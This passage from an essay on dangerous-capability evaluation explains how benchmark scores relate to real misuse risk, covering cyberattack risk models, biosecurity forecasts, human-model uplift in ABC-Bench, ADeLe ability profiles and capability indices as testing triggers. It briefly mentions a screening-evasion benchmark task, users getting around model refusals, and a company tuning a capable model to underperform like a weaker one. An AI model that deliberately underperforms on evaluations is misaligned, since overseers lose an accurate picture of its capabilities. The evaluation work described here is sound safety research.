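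The exact figure of 16% means little because it depends on the tiny positive number Fourati substituted for a zero score, which would otherwise have made the geometric mean zero. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 40%. A weakness also matters only if the task requires the ability the model lacks. For example, a model that can't store memories may have no trouble with an attack that takes ten minutes.

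### From completing a task to causing harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use this kind of arithmetic to estimate the risk from real cyberattacks. They modelled nine types of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by a state. For each, they estimated

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

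A model could triple the expected harm by letting each attacker make three times as many attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. A test that measures only the success rate would not detect this increase.

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and stealing data. An attacker can do some steps in more than one way. Suppose one method works 50% of the time and another 10%. If the attacker needs both, the chance is 5%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 55%. If the attacker can try only one, it is 50% at best.

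Experts then estimated an attacker's chance of succeeding at each step with help from a model that could solve benchmark problems of a given difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains how to combine the estimates. A computer repeatedly draws values from the range each expert considers plausible, which gives a spread of possible harms instead of a single number.

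In seven of the nine types of attack, the estimated risk was higher with the AI models available at the time than without AI. But nine human experts gave estimates for only one type, and the researchers used AI models to simulate experts for the rest. They also had no suitable benchmark for some steps, such as deceiving an employee, so they extrapolated from tests of technical hacking. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their method is more useful for identifying which step people disagree about and which missing test would most help settle the disagreement.

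Forecasts about biology show how hard it is to turn a test score into an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

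A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was still 0.3%, although o3 had already passed the test. It fell to 0.2% after participants learned that AI had not significantly helped beginners in the laboratory trial. The median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

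So a hypothetical exam result changed estimates more than a hypothetical laboratory result did, even though laboratory work is much closer to the actual danger. Differences in the surveys' participants, and slight differences in how they defined an outbreak, may explain some of this. People in the earlier survey may also have taken an early success on the exam as a sign that AI in general was progressing much faster than they had expected. In that case, their 1.5% estimate partly reflected what else they thought such an AI could do.

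### When somebody else supplies the missing ability

Kim Peek couldn't button his clothes, but someone else could do it for him without affecting his memory for books. Many savants depend on carers or colleagues in this way. C.A., the young calendar calculator, needed an adult's help with his Lego models. Someone who saw only the finished model would have overestimated what he could do alone, but testing him alone would have underestimated what he and the adult could build together.

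Suppose a person helps the model with the five-step task. The person succeeds 80% of the time at the model's weak step but only 30% of the time at each of the others. Working alone, the person would complete the task less than 1% of the time and the model 6.6%. If the person does the weak step and the model does the other four, they will succeed 52% of the time. A developer who tested them separately might think that neither was dangerous.

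A tool or a second model can also fill the gap. GPT-5 did much better at searching for hidden tokens when researchers described the pictures in words, which another model with better vision could have done. But help works only if the helper can do the missing step and the two can pass work to each other. The beginners in the laboratory trial, for example, often couldn't tell when a model's advice was wrong.

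The helper may not need much expertise. In an experiment described in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot and details of the samples. When a program failed to run, the person pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. All three attempts produced the right DNA.

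The model did better here than in a simulation where it worked alone, even though it could have checked its programs there too. Liu and colleagues suggest that it didn't always check them thoroughly, whereas the person kept returning errors until the program ran. Three successes don't establish a high success rate, since the true rate could still be as low as about 30%. But they show that a model can fail alone because it lacks something that is very easy to provide.

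### Comparing a model's abilities with what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a systematic way to look for the missing ability. ADeLe rates each question on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

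In their simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task needs 4. Someone comparing averages would expect it to succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25. By comparing each ability with the matching demand, the developer can also see which improvement, or which kind of help, would make the task possible.

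One of the demands is length. Ten easy sums require no more mathematical skill than one, but they give a model more chances to slip. If researchers mark the ten sums as a single question, they may mistake slips for an inability to add.

The researchers rated 16,108 questions and used the ratings to predict which ones each of 15 models would answer correctly. They measured how often a question a model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The method averaged 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figure fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on unfamiliar benchmarks.

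Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and one of Meta's Llama models will succeed on new tasks. But in the 2025 paper, the two models' results on the measure above were 88% and 87% for familiar tasks, and 85% and 84% for unfamiliar ones. The lower figures matter more for judging danger, because a developer would be predicting success at something unlike an ordinary exam.

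ADeLe has other limits for this purpose. Few of its questions require a model to act over many steps, and none use pictures or robots. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a dishonest company could use the published ratings to make a capable model answer the easier questions correctly and miss the harder ones, as a weaker model would.

### Testing the whole chain

ABC-Bench breaks a dangerous project down into practical steps, rather than breaking a question down into abilities as ADeLe does. One of its design principles is that a benchmark's tasks should together cover a path to harm. Its three tasks are designing pieces of DNA, disguising them from the companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and programming a robot to join the pieces. They leave out steps such as choosing an organism and obtaining a sample.

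Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00 on the three tasks, while human experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20. The benchmark gives partial credit, so a design that meets most of the criteria can get a high score and still be useless. The model's 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that it disguises the DNA successfully 78% of the time, and multiplying its three scores doesn't show that it would complete all three steps 73% of the time. The experts' scores may also be too low, because they had to write code for work that many biologists would do with dedicated design software.

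GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused every question in the screening task. A developer shouldn't count these refusals as a zero in the chain, because a user who got around them might find that the model had the ability.

The two methods work best together, since ADeLe can suggest why a model fails at a step and ABC-Bench can check whether it fails in practice. A developer could combine them in a procedure like this:

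1. List the abilities and steps that the harmful task requires, including ordinary ones such as noticing a mistake. Record any that have no test.
2. Test each one separately. Count complete successes, and keep refusals apart from failures.
3. Test the whole task, because a model may do every step well and still lose track of the plan. A model with a 6.6% chance of success has about an even chance of failing ten times in a row, so the developer would need about 45 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed once.
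4. Repeat the test with the help that a likely attacker would have, such as a search engine, a second model or a person with some training.
5. Keep track of the weakest ability, and test the whole task again when it improves or when a new tool could replace it.

Testing each step separately matters even if the developer also tests the whole task. A model that fails the whole task ten times in a row could be bad at every step, or it could be one improvement away from succeeding. The developer needs to know which, because the second kind of model could become dangerous with the next update.

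### A general index as a trigger

Nobody can run this procedure for every harmful task on every model. It takes less work to use a general index to decide which models need closer tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index can rate a model with results from as few as four benchmarks, and developers often publish such results anyway.

An index also predicts an unfamiliar ability better than one test does, because the peculiarities of the individual tests partly cancel out. If every pair of abilities correlates at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with a further ability at

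*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With ten tests and *r* = 0.43, the correlation between the index and the further ability is 0.62. A model two standard deviations above average on the index then has about a 16% chance of reaching the same level in the further ability, compared with 10% if the developer had used only one test.

Lewis's objection to such scales matters little here, because a trigger only needs a roughly correct ranking of models. The ADeLe Team makes the more relevant objection that a single number predicts success at particular tasks less well than a profile of many abilities does.

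The main drawback of an index is that it misses specialists. Suppose a developer runs closer tests only on models that score at least one standard deviation above average on a ten-test index, which is about one model in six. Among models two standard deviations above average in the dangerous ability, this rule would miss about 8% if the abilities correlate at 0.68, and about 29% if they correlate at 0.43.

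Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. It now publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, which includes extra hacking benchmarks and can rate models that have no general score. A second trigger based on such an index would catch some of the specialised models that a general one misses, but only in fields that already have good benchmarks. A developer that has deliberately trained a model on biology or hacking should run the closer tests whatever the model's general score, because that training is a specific reason to expect the model to be more capable in that field than the score suggests.
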